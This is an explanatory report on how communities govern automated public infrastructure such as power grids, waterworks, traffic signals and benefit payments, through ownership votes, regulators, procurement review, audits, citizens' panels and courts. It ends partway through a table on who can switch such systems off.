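# Democratic control of automated public infrastructure, and its limits in emergencies and deadlock

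## What is automated public infrastructure, and what is final authority over it?

Automated public infrastructure is an essential public service in which machines make and carry out at least some operating decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include power grids, waterworks, traffic signals and benefit payments. The machines follow an *operating rule*, which consists of an objective, such as keeping traffic moving, together with limits and priorities. A community has democratic control of the service if it holds *final authority*, meaning the power to set the operating rules, inspect what the system does, stop it, and replace it or its operator. It may use that power directly, by a vote, or through a council, a legislature or a regulator. Much of the difficulty of democratic control arises because such bodies take days or months to act and sometimes cannot agree at all,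 while pumps and relays must operate every second.

### Four automated services

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some electricity customers so that the whole grid does not collapse. A grid has to match generation to consumption continuously. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). If it falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects more generators and the shortage grows. To prevent this, relays in substations measure the frequency, and each one opens a circuit breaker when it drops below a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. The first group of neighbourhoods loses power within a fraction of a second, and another group follows if the frequency keeps falling. Whoever assigned circuits to those groups, long before the failure,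 decided which neighbourhoods would lose power.

Slower shortages give control-room staff time to order power cuts. Kroposki (2025) reports in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that demand reached 69 gigawatts during the Texas freeze of 15 February 2021, above the 67 gigawatts considered an extreme winter peak.

A water treatment works adds chemicals that make fine particles clump together, filters out the clumps, and doses the water with a disinfectant such as chlorine. Sensors measure the water's flow, cloudiness and remaining chlorine. A programmable logic controller, which is a rugged industrial computer, compares each reading with a target and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump to close the gap. Choosing the chlorine target means weighing health risks, because more chlorine gives more protection against microbes in the pipes but also produces more chemical by-products that carry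 their own risks.

Adaptive traffic signals use detectors in the road or cameras above it to count vehicles. A computer then recalculates how long each approach gets a green light and how to coordinate the signals at neighbouring junctions. The computer needs a quantity to minimise, such as total delay. If it counts only vehicles, it treats a bus with fifty passengers the same as a car with one, and ignores any pedestrian the detectors have not registered.

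Unlike the other services, which rely on sensors, automated benefit payments rely on records. The system takes a claimant's details, compares them with payroll or tax data, applies the eligibility tests, calculates an amount and sends the money. It may also suspend a payment when the records change. An error in one line of code affects every claimant to whom that line applies, and a household without savings cannot wait long for the correction.

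### Fixed automation, learning systems and agents

Most people today would not call a relay that trips at a set frequency artificial intelligence, but official definitions are wider. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, count older automation as a kind of AI and then sort the field by technique. Seven partner agencies joined them in the guidance, including the US National Security Agency, which announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Under such a wide definition, a reader learns almost nothing from being told that a utility "uses AI". Kroposki, who directs power systems research at a US national laboratory, makes the same point about the grid, where engineers have used AI for decades and language models and other generative tools are new.

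Fixed automation runs instructions that an engineer wrote, for example in ladder logic, which programs industrial controllers using diagrams that look like ladders. An inspector can read such a program and work out what it will do. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. For example, a training procedure fits the formula that links the weather to tomorrow's demand, instead of an engineer writing it. The system's accuracy can drift as conditions move away from the training data, and engineers may be unable to explain a particular output. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems that answer prompts in words, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same question can get different answers. They also make up plausible falsehoods, so the nine agencies judge that operators should almost certainly not let them make safety decisions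 in control systems.

An AI agent is software that uses such models to start actions on its own. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, from the German publisher Haufe, offers a more useful test than the label "agent". It asks whether the software may only read data or may also write it. At one distribution company, a pilot tool for grid planning requests missing documents by itself and enters what it finds in the planning records, and staff check the results. A Fraunhofer research institute has built an agent for grid control rooms that has less power than the planning tool, though it sounds more alarming, because it could only read data in the pilots the institute described.

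Most of the uses of AI that utilities report in late 2026 are forecasting, inspection and advice. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection from the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that American electricity companies use deep learning in forecasting demand and weather, in managing trees near power lines, and in demand response, in which customers cut their consumption at busy times. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told the outlet that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find failing equipment early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to rank maintenance jobs.

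The organisations that balance whole regional grids are closer to live control, but they too use software mostly for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations. California's grid operator is experimenting with a generative tool that searches real-time data for early signs of trouble, according to Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*. That article relies on a software vendor's report, so the claim deserves some caution. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also paying for tools to support operators in real time.

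Duke Energy uses AI agents in grid planning to prepare data for interconnection studies, which test whether the grid can take a new power station. Amazon's cloud division, which supplies the agents, claims that they cut about two weeks of manual work to hours. Duke's engineers still make the final engineering decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*.

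Some modern controllers are an exception to this pattern of advice because a learned model is part of the control loop. CISA and its partners note that these controllers run small pre-trained models for local tasks, including load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state.

How far this has spread is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from utilities and their suppliers describing themselves. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* reports an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, some from oil and gas, in which 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it or at an early stage. EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry, is still developing a common way to test whether an AI tool is ready for operational use, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Connecticut's attorney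 general, William Tong, has complained that his office knows the state's utilities use AI but that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

New York may be the first state to get a fuller account of how its utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days, and it will use the reports to work out what regulation is needed, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

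Automated advice can still include a policy choice. If a model ranks repair jobs by the revenue at risk, crews will go to the business district first, even if a manager signs every work order.

### Three layers of decision

People make decisions about an automated service at three layers, from lowest to highest: single actions in moment-to-moment operation, the operating rule, and who owns the system and may change its rules.

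| Service | Operation | Operating rule | Ownership and power over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Opening one breaker | Which circuits go first and which are exempt | Who owns the grid, and who approves the shedding plan |
| Water treatment | Speeding up a dosing pump | The chlorine target and the alarm limits | Who owns the works, and who may alter the target |
| Traffic signals | Extending a green light by five seconds | The weight of cars, buses and pedestrians | Who controls the software, and who may alter the weights |
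| Benefit payments | Paying one claim | The eligibility tests and the grounds for suspension | Who writes the tests, and who runs the code |

Final authority requires an operating rule and power over that rule, but not control of every action, which is impossible in some services. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of combining people with AI in critical infrastructure. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts alone within preset safety limits. The paper accepts this arrangement for jobs such as balancing load in milliseconds, where people are too slow. A human *on the loop* supervises and can step in. A human *in the loop* must approve an action before it happens. A human *in command* sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for passing a matter to a higher level, and the machine works within them.

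Sharma and Pursiainen reserve the human in command mainly for crises and disaster recovery, but the idea also applies to routine operation. Even when a breaker trips automatically, someone chose the grid frequency that triggers it and listed the circuit it disconnects. Some person or body is therefore in command of it outside emergencies too, and the political question is who that is.

Approving every action would give a community less control than it seems to. For example, a clerk might have to approve each benefit decision under eligibility tests that a contractor wrote. She could catch an occasional mistake but not change who qualifies, and with thousands of cases waiting she would probably stop looking closely.

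Control of the operating rule is fragile without control of the layer above it, which determines who can change the rule. A council may instruct its traffic system to favour buses, but if the contract lets the vendor reset the weights in the next software update, the council's decision lasts only until then. Formal ownership is also not enough if nobody attends to the rules. A city can own its waterworks outright and still run them on factory settings that no elected official has ever seen. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, Mushkani (2026) argues that when cities treat AI systems as neutral tools, they leave the algorithmic part of city government to market incentives, vendor defaults or technical convenience. His cases are streets, but his argument does not rely on anything specific to them.

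The layers overlap, and learning systems make them harder to separate. When a system runs on fixed logic, its operating rule is a text that a council can adopt and an engineer can check against the machine. But part of a learned model's rule lies in its training data, so retraining the model can change which neighbourhood gets its repairs first, even if nobody proposed a change of policy. A community that wants final authority over such a system has to examine its results as well as its instructions, which is why the definition includes the power to inspect. At present that power may be mostly formal. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

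### Stops, overrides and missing decisions

A *stop* halts an automated system or part of it. An *override* replaces the machine's decision with another while the service continues. A traffic operator overrides the controller by holding a green light for an ambulance, and stops it by switching it off.

A *safe fallback state* is a simpler way of running the service, tested in advance, to which it can switch when someone stops the automated controller. Traffic signals can return to a fixed timetable, and waterworks staff can set the pumps by hand. Without a fallback, the power to stop the controller may be worth little, since no sensible official would use it if doing so ended the disinfection of a city's drinking water. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and to include in their incident procedures how staff can bypass or replace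 the AI. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

An *emergency* is a situation in which serious harm will occur before the ordinary procedure can produce a decision, so whether a situation is an emergency depends on the procedure. No council can decide in the seconds that a failing power station leaves. A drought leaves months, which is enough for a council that meets weekly but perhaps not for a legislature that has adjourned for the year. A public body can prepare for emergencies by approving a *pre-authorised action*, a step that a machine or an officer may later take without asking again. Automatic load shedding is an example wherever a public body has approved the plan.

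A *deadlock* occurs when a body that must decide cannot produce a valid decision, for instance because six councillors split three to three. The *default outcome* is what happens to the service if nobody decides. In an automated service, the default is easy to overlook because the machine often keeps applying the old rule, so councillors who prefer that rule get their way without winning a vote. Other defaults are more noticeable, such as a software licence expiring, or payments stopping because the legal authority to spend money has run out.

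### Who loses power: an invented example

Operating rules can decide who loses out in a shortage, though they look purely technical until then. For example, a hypothetical town uses 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The North district uses 50 MW, including 10 MW for a hospital. Centre uses 30 MW, and South, where many residents depend on medical devices at home, uses 20 MW. A shortage forces the town to cut 20 MW for two hours, so some users will go without a total of 40 megawatt-hours (MWh).

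An outage costs $5,000 per MWh in North, $12,000 in Centre, where the shops and offices are, and $2,000 in South. These figures include lost trade and spoiled goods, but not the danger to a patient whose ventilator stops.

The town considers three operating rules. The proportional rule cuts every district by a fifth. The least-cost rule cuts wherever an outage is cheapest. The protective rule exempts South and the hospital and spreads the cut evenly over the other 70 MW.

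| Rule | North | Centre | South | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 MW, $100,000 | 6 MW, $144,000 | 4 MW, $16,000 | $260,000 |
| Least-cost | 0 | 0 | 20 MW, $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Protective | 11.4 MW, $114,000 | 8.6 MW, $206,000 | 0 | $320,000 |

All three rules shed 20 MW, and all three save the grid. Engineering gives no reason to prefer one of them.

There is a serious case for the least-cost rule, which saves the town $180,000 compared with the proportional rule. North and Centre together save $244,000, so they could pay South the extra $64,000 it loses and still be $180,000 better off. But the rule does not require them to pay, and a later payment would not help a patient whose ventilator had already stopped.

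The rule also depends heavily on the cost entered for South, which it selects because $2,000 is less than North's $5,000. If the town priced the medical danger and South's figure rose above $5,000, the same rule would take all 20 MW from North, outside the hospital, at a cost of $200,000, because the computer minimises whatever cost somebody enters. The protective rule therefore contains a further choice, which is to spend $120,000 more than this to share the burden between North and Centre, without protecting South or the hospital any better. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth paying for.

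Mushkani objects in general to collapsing different values into one score, and his studies in Montréal give this objection some support. Residents who rated streets agreed more about some plainly visible qualities than about how inclusive a street was. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left real disagreement on others, which an average would have hidden. His samples were small (12 people in one study and 28 in another), and rating a street has lower stakes than deciding who loses power.

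Suppose now that the town chooses a rule democratically, with each district casting one vote for the rule under which it loses least. North and Centre lose nothing under the least-cost rule and vote for it, while South votes for the protective rule. The least-cost rule wins by two to one. It would also beat either of the other rules one-on-one, so the order of voting makes no difference. Weighting the votes by electricity use would widen the margin to 80 against 20.

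This vote assumes that voters do not care about neighbours on ventilators, though real voters may. On that assumption, the smallest district bears the whole loss even though the community set the operating rule and the machine followed it exactly. Majority control alone does not protect a minority. South needs a protection that ranks above the operating rule, such as a charter provision that a simple majority of districts cannot repeal and that bars any shedding plan from cutting off homes with medical devices while other load remains. But whoever can block the repeal of that provision can also block a change that the town later turns out to need.

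## How can a community direct these systems in ordinary times?

The town in that example chose its shedding plan in a single vote, but few real communities vote on operating rules. Communities usually influence these rules by owning or regulating the utility, controlling what it may buy, inspecting the systems it runs, or taking it to court. Some of these mechanisms produce only advice, and others need someone with money and a lawyer to start them.

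### Public ownership and votes on who owns the grid

A city, district or state may own the utility and let residents elect its board. This kind of board comes closest to full final authority, because at an ordinary meeting it can change a shedding list, reject a new controller or dismiss the general manager.

Much depends on who elects the board. Salt River Project (SRP), a public power district that supplies more than a million customers around Phoenix, gives landowners votes in proportion to their acreage for most of its board seats. The US Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Ball v. James* in 1981. Tenants who own no land have no vote. Weighting votes by electricity use widened the majority against South in the invented town, and weighting them by acreage could widen the majority against people who rent flats. Still, an elected board does raise awkward questions inside the utility.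 SRP's elected members have been asking whether the utility and its customers must bear the added costs and risks of serving data centres, according to *Data analyst says APS is shifting data center energy costs to others* (2026), a report from the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ.

Residents can also vote to change who owns the infrastructure. On 22 September 2013 Hamburg's voters decided by 50.9% to 49.1% that the city should buy back its electricity, gas and district-heating networks. The city government had opposed the purchase, preferring the 25.1% stakes it already held, but it accepted the result. It took over the electricity grid in 2014, the gas network in 2018 and the heating network in 2019. Six weeks after the Hamburg vote, Berliners backed a similar plan for their electricity grid by more than four to one, but it failed because the yes votes fell just short of the required quarter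 of the electorate.

In Maine, by contrast, about 70% of voters on 7 November 2023 rejected a plan to buy out the state's two large investor-owned electricity companies and hand the grid to Pine Tree Power, a new non-profit utility with a mostly elected board. Campaigns funded by the companies' owners spent close to $40 million, while supporters spent roughly $1 million. Such lopsided spending is good evidence for the complaint that a few interests dominate public participation, but it does not prove that money decided the result. The margin was wide, and voters also had reason to be cautious because opponents estimated the buyout would cost $13.5 billion and supporters estimated far less.

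All three votes were about ownership, not operating rules. Hamburg's vote gave residents no say over which neighbourhoods lose power first. Public ownership makes it easier to change such a rule later, but someone on the new owner's side has to take up the issue, and Hamburg's residents do not elect the board of the company that runs their grid.

### State regulators in 2026

Most American households buy electricity from an investor-owned local monopoly supervised by a state commission. In Arizona, voters elect the five commissioners. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard* (2026), the state constitution lets the commission set rates and make rules on the "service and operations" of utilities. That power appears broad enough to cover a load-shedding list or the objective of an automated controller.

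Much of a commission's work is setting prices, in a proceeding called a rate case. Arizona Capitol Times' *What is a rate case?* (2026) describes the steps. The utility starts the case by applying to recover its costs, typically every three to five years. Commission staff check the application, and other parties may apply to intervene, which means taking part formally and presenting evidence. A judge hears the case and recommends an order, and the commissioners then amend it and vote. Arizona Public Service (APS), which has 1.5 million customers, applied for a 14% increase in June 2025. Hearings opened on 18 May 2026 with nearly four hours of public testimony, and the commission will probably vote in December, about eighteen months after APS applied, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *APS rate case kicks off with hours of protest* (2026).

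A rate case comes late for anyone who wants to influence an automated system, because the application rests on what the utility spent in a past twelve-month period. By then, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson told the newspaper, utilities "have taken the risk and spent the money". A commission may therefore first encounter a new control system as a cost on the bill. It can threaten the company by refusing to make customers pay for the system, but the refusal does not change the operating rule. The commission also cannot easily throw out the whole application, according to Cynthia Zwick, director of the Residential Utility Consumer Office (RUCO), the state agency that represents household customers.

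Regulators have only begun to ask about AI. A legal review published by Mondaq (2026) found that, as of August, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026) reports that she opened it on 24 March. The inquiry asks electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI in forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and the commission promised a workshop before the end of the year. However, the notice only requests the companies' participation, and it presents the inquiry mainly as a way to bring AI into daily operations. The commission has constitutional power over how utilities operate, but so far it has used that power on AI only to invite information.

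New York's commission went further in September. According to Utility Dive, it ordered each utility to list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commissioners cited concerns including made-up output, bias, cyberattack and "functional brittleness", the tendency of a tool to fail when conditions change. They defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition could cover a good deal of old automation, and what a utility chooses to leave out may be the most important part of its report.

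National Grid has since told WXXI News that it will provide the inventory. The 60-day deadline falls in mid-November 2026. So far New York has required its utilities to disclose what they do, but not to change it.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator to make utilities report the full scope of their AI use, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. They want details of each system, its level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved, WSHU reports. Public officials can start the process this way, but a petition does not by itself oblige the utilities to answer, and the regulator has to decide whether to take it up.

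Mandatory reliability standards already bind American power generators whatever software they use, and the federal energy regulator enforces them. Mondaq's review describes these standards itself, so its term "regulatory vacuum" is too strong. The cybersecurity standards require companies to control changes to critical systems. According to the review, this will probably be difficult when a vendor updates its model often. The review also leaves open whether a violation caused by an AI system brings the same penalties as one caused by a person. The states lack guidance on what an AI system may decide and for whose benefit.

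### Who regulates the regulators?

Critics of Arizona's commission doubt that its members are independent of the companies they supervise, as regulators are supposed to be. KJZZ's *Reports on GOP PAC add to questions* (2026) describes records that the Energy & Policy Institute, a watchdog group, obtained. According to the group, Commissioner Kevin Thompson helped solicit $50,000 corporate sponsorships for forums where companies would meet regulators, and all five commissioners attended at least one. The president of the body that runs the forums says they are proper because nobody takes official action there. Thompson did not answer the station's request for comment. The allegations came out during his re-election campaign. They concern access to commissioners, and KJZZ does not report that a sponsor obtained a particular decision. But access matters when the subject is technical, because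 a commissioner who learns about grid software mainly from companies that sell or use it will hear less about who is harmed by its mistakes.

Political control from above also threatens independence. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert federal agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the ruling as an attempt to trade some expertise for greater accountability, since voters know who the president is. Because state commissions rest on state law, the ruling matters here mainly for federal bodies such as the energy regulator that enforces the reliability standards.

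The best answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to fund someone to argue the other side. An ordinary household cannot spend eighteen months on a rate case, but a public agency with lawyers can, and Arizona's Residential Utility Consumer Office has even taken the Arizona Corporation Commission to court. Elections help less than hoped, since outside groups have put nearly $2 million into this year's race for two seats on the commission, KJZZ reports. A consumer office also cannot challenge a system it doesn't know about, so New York's inventory of automated systems could matter even if it changes nothing by itself.

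### Approval before purchase

A city council can avoid the problem of the late rate case by voting on a system before it arrives. San Diego began requiring such votes after a bad experience with streetlights. In 2016 its council approved thousands of "smart" streetlights to save energy and collect traffic data, without a public debate about surveillance. The lights carried cameras, police began using the footage in 2018, and many residents learned of this only in 2019.

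In 2022 the council passed an ordinance on surveillance technology. For each system, the department that uses it must write an impact report and a use policy and hold public meetings. An advisory privacy board then reviews the documents, and the council votes. Departments had one year to put the technology they already used through this process. They found more than 300 items, far more than the board could examine in that time, so the council extended the deadline in 2023. In early 2024 it narrowed the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology and exempted some routine systems.

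Evidence on the ordinance's effect is mixed. The ordinance forced the police to publish a plan for a new network of 500 streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers, so this time residents could argue about a written proposal. The privacy board recommended rejecting the plan, but the council, which was entitled to overrule the board, approved it in August 2023.

San Diego also provides the strongest local evidence for the complaint that review delays useful systems. A rule that puts a routine office tool through the same review as a camera network wastes everyone's time. In a national example from Caputo, the federal government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 public comments. No one would want a waterworks to wait that long to correct its chlorine target, which is a number of the same kind.

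The backlog did not stop San Diego's existing systems, however, because the extension let departments keep using them while they waited for review. Much of the remaining delay comes from reviewing every system at the same depth, which a better rule can avoid. Hasty decisions can also be expensive. In December 2008 Chicago's council approved a 75-year lease of the city's parking meters, for about $1.15 billion, two days after the mayor announced it. The city's inspector general later estimated that the meters had been worth nearly $1 billion more. Wilden reports that uneven output and a lack of auditability are holding back wider use of AI in the utility business, so a review that makes a system auditable could bring it into service sooner.

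### Contracts and budgets

Chicago's parking meter lease shows how a contract can bind later councils. The city has to compensate the private company that holds the lease when it takes metered spaces out of use, so a later council may have to pay to replace parking with a bus lane.

A contract can also protect a council's power over the operating rule. Mushkani recommends that cities' AI purchase contracts include disclosure, audit access, limits on the system's decisions, clauses on updates, and a sunset, a date on which the arrangement expires unless the city renews it. For learned models, the clause on updates matters most. Caputo proposes a legal test for government agencies that would also suit a city contract. If an update changed a system so much that it effectively amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to repeat the public process, as for any other rule change.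 The threshold is hard to set. If every security patch counted as a rule change, the city would face a backlog like San Diego's, and if the vendor decided what counted, the clause would give the council little protection.

Secrecy is the usual obstacle. Mondaq advises power generators to require nondisclosure agreements and limits on use when they share operating data with AI vendors. This is sound commercial advice, but terms meant to keep the data from competitors can also keep it from a council or a journalist, unless the contract makes an exception for public auditors.

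The annual budget gives a council another chance to direct these systems, but refusing money is a clumsy way to change a rule. If a council declines to pay for a new version of its traffic system, the old version usually keeps running with the old weights. Most of the evidence here comes from individual cases like Chicago's, and it shows more about the damage bad terms do than about how often good terms work.

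### Impact assessments, registers and audits

Before a system goes live, an agency can use an impact assessment to describe the harm it might do. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, has required federal departments to complete these assessments since April 2020. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, from little and reversible harm to grave and lasting harm. The department then publishes the completed assessment. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. This graded approach is the obvious answer to San Diego's problem, because low-risk tools get a light review.

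Compliance has been hard to judge. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues published a register of about 300 uses of automated tools by Canadian public bodies, when the federal government's site carried fewer than 20 assessments. The comparison overstates any breach, because the directive did not cover systems that predated it and many of the tools make no decisions about people. But the public could not tell from the published record which departments had skipped a required assessment. Departments also score themselves. The directive covers federal decisions, such as those on immigration and benefits, but not the provincial grids and city waterworks that Canadians also depend on.

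A public register is quicker to make but imposes fewer obligations. The US government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. Reporters and legislators can use such a list as a starting point for inquiries, but a claimant can't use it to find out whether an algorithm delayed her payment or to get the problem corrected.

Auditors examine the system itself instead of relying on the agency's description. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which chooses its own subjects, reported on nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Only three met all its basic requirements, and the other six fell short on matters such as control over performance, bias and unauthorised access. The court can publish its findings but cannot enforce them, so parliament or the agency has to act. An audit also needs records, which most utilities may lack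 if Wilden's expert is right.

A live trial can reveal problems that paperwork and earlier tests miss, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-fraud model. The city spent years developing Smart Check, which was meant to pick out benefit applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The developers chose a model whose workings people could inspect, tested it for bias, and found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. They reweighted the training data to correct this. In 2023 the city ran the model on live applications for about three months. This time the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped it in November 2023.

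This can fairly be called a success for democratic control, though an expensive one. The checks before the trial were more careful than those most governments attempt, but only the live test showed how the model would behave on new applicants. The city also had something to compare the results with and was willing to stop when they disappointed. A council that adopts only Amsterdam's questionnaire leaves out the stronger part of its method.

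### Citizens' panels, and whether the public knows enough

An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check before the trial, but the city went ahead, just as San Diego's council overruled its privacy board. A panel's influence therefore depends on what officials must do with its conclusions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for this, which was made for AI companies and regulators but applies equally well to a waterworks.

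At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 a panel informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and how to interpret the answer. At level 2 the panel writes a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it through a procedure set in advance. At level 3 the panel's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the panel's remit. At level 4 a condition, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process, so officials cannot avoid the panel by not convening it. At level 5 democratic bodies also control when and how these processes run. The advisory bodies in Amsterdam and San Diego had roughly the power of level 1, although neither city chose the members by lot, which is how many citizens' panels are selected.

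Ovadya and colleagues warn that more power is not always better, because a binding panel can lock in a bad decision if its members are unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy for outsiders to manipulate. The authority must also be legally able to bind itself, and the public must know about the panel and accept it. Choosing members by lot partly protects against manipulation because lobbyists cannot arrange who sits on the panel, although they can still try to influence the evidence.

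A common objection to panels is that ordinary people do not understand power grids. Caputo describes a trap in which government needs expertise to manage complicated technology, but that expertise makes its decisions hard for the public, legislators and judges to check. He quotes Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." It seems optimistic to expect ordinary people on a panel to do better.

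A citizens' panel can leave the design of the controller to engineers and focus on the operating rule, where the hard choices, such as how evenly to spread an outage, are not engineering questions. Some evidence from the electricity industry suggests that the public can weigh such choices. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas power companies gathered random samples of their customers to study and discuss how to meet future demand. The share of customers willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. The companies used the results in their plans, and in 1999 the state adopted a renewable energy requirement, though other political pressures also helped to produce that law. The customers learned enough to change their minds about a trade-off, as the task required, but the results do not show that they could have found a fault in the dispatch software.

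For that kind of fault, a community needs specialists who do not work for the utility, and they can come from outside government. On 2 October 2026 Abhay Padgaonkar, a data analyst and APS customer, sent Arizona's commission an analysis suggesting that large users such as data centres had underpaid by $600 million, at other customers' expense. A week later the attorney general urged the commission to investigate. APS calls such claims misleading. The commission also disagrees with the analysis, and points out that he could have intervened in the rate case, as 23 other parties had. It is still unsettled whether he is right, but the episode shows that one skilled customer can force an institution to answer in public, and that the institution may prefer him to use a slower procedure.

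Caputo hopes that AI will make checking easier by translating technical records into plain terms and identifying the assumptions that matter. This is plausible but largely a proposal. A panel that relies on an AI summary of an AI controller also has to know who tested the AI that wrote the summary.

Panels also take time. In Mushkani's Montréal project, tuning an image generator to residents' preferences for public spaces took two years of work with 30 community organisations. When residents compared the tuned model with the original, 700 of their 2,100 judgments favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A panel will not give officials a clear instruction on every setting, so it makes more sense to ask about the few choices on which people hold definite views.

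### Courts

Of these mechanisms, only a court allows a small group to stop a government from using a system that the majority supports. The leading European case concerned SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records on residents to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used. Civil-rights organisations and two well-known writers sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was too opaque and too difficult to verify. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

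The ruling had an immediate but narrow effect. It rejected a secret way of looking for fraud and left the state free to try an open one, as Amsterdam soon did. Judges generally ask whether a system breaks a law or violates a right, and many disputes about infrastructure involve neither. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that democracies should therefore look at the policy inside an AI system, meaning how it distributes resources and respect, before they look at rights. In the town's shedding plan, for example, a judge might protect a patient on a ventilator in South, but no right determines how North and Centre should divide the rest of the shortage.

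But South needs rights, because it would probably also lose before an elected board or a council. The essay's preference for policy suits disputes between groups that can each hope to win a majority some day, but it does less for groups without that hope.

Courts can also be slow, and a challenged policy can stay in effect while they decide. In late 2024 Arizona's commission adopted a policy that lets utilities ask to adjust their prices every year by a formula, without the usual close examination. APS argues that the present procedure leaves its prices up to three years behind its costs. RUCO sued, and the state's Court of Appeals found that the commission had broken rule-making statutes. The commission appealed, and the Arizona Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court. In February 2026, with the dispute still unresolved, the commission approved the first such formula for a gas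 company, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *How would APS and TEP's formula rate adjustments work?* (2026). RUCO appealed that approval too.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Who can start it | What it can compel | How long it takes | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected utility board | Board members; voters at elections | Any change to the rules or the management | Weeks, or until the next election | Depends on who may vote: SRP favours large landowners |
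| Ownership referendum | Petitioners or a legislature | A change of owner | Years: Hamburg took six after its vote | Hamburg bought its networks; Maine refused |
| State regulator | The utility in rate cases; commissioners in inquiries | Prices, disclosure and rules of service | About 18 months for the APS rate case; 60 days for New York's first reports | Strong on prices; no known change yet to how AI runs |
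| Council approval before purchase | The department that wants the system | Refusal, or conditions on use | Months, or years with a backlog | San Diego got public plans, then a backlog and exemptions |
| Contract and budget | The council or the purchasing department | Audit access, limits on updates, an end date | Set at signing; budgets return yearly | Chicago's lease shows the cost of bad terms; little evidence on good ones |
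| Impact assessment and register | The agency that runs the system | Disclosure, and in Canada human decisions at high risk | Weeks to months | Canada published few assessments; its directive had large gaps |
| Citizens' panel | Usually the authority; a preset condition at level 4 | Nothing at level 1; a binding decision from level 3 | A weekend to two years | Texas customers changed their views; two cities overruled advisory bodies |
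| Audit | An audit office, a regulator or the operator | Usually publication only | Months | Six of nine Dutch algorithms fell short |
| Court | Anyone with legal standing and money | An end to unlawful use | About two years for SyRI; longer with appeals | SyRI ended; Arizona's formula policy continued during the case |

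## Who can legally and technically switch these systems off?

The judges in The Hague could end SyRI because the Dutch government ran the system itself and obeyed the ruling. In many public services, however, the body with the legal right to stop a system needs someone else to do it. Its right comes from ownership, a contract or a statute, but stopping the system takes passwords, a network connection or a physical switch, and the knowledge to use them without causing damage.

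Suppose a town owns a waterworks and pays a private company to run it. The company uses a chlorine-dosing controller whose vendor keeps part of the software on a cloud company's servers. After odd readings one Friday evening, the council votes to stop the controller. Nobody disputes its right to do so, but no town employee has a login. The operating company's night shift can set the pumps by hand for a while, but only the vendor can switch off the software that keeps sending the pumps new targets, and its support desk is closed until Monday.

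| Party | Usual source of its legal right | What it can usually do in practice |
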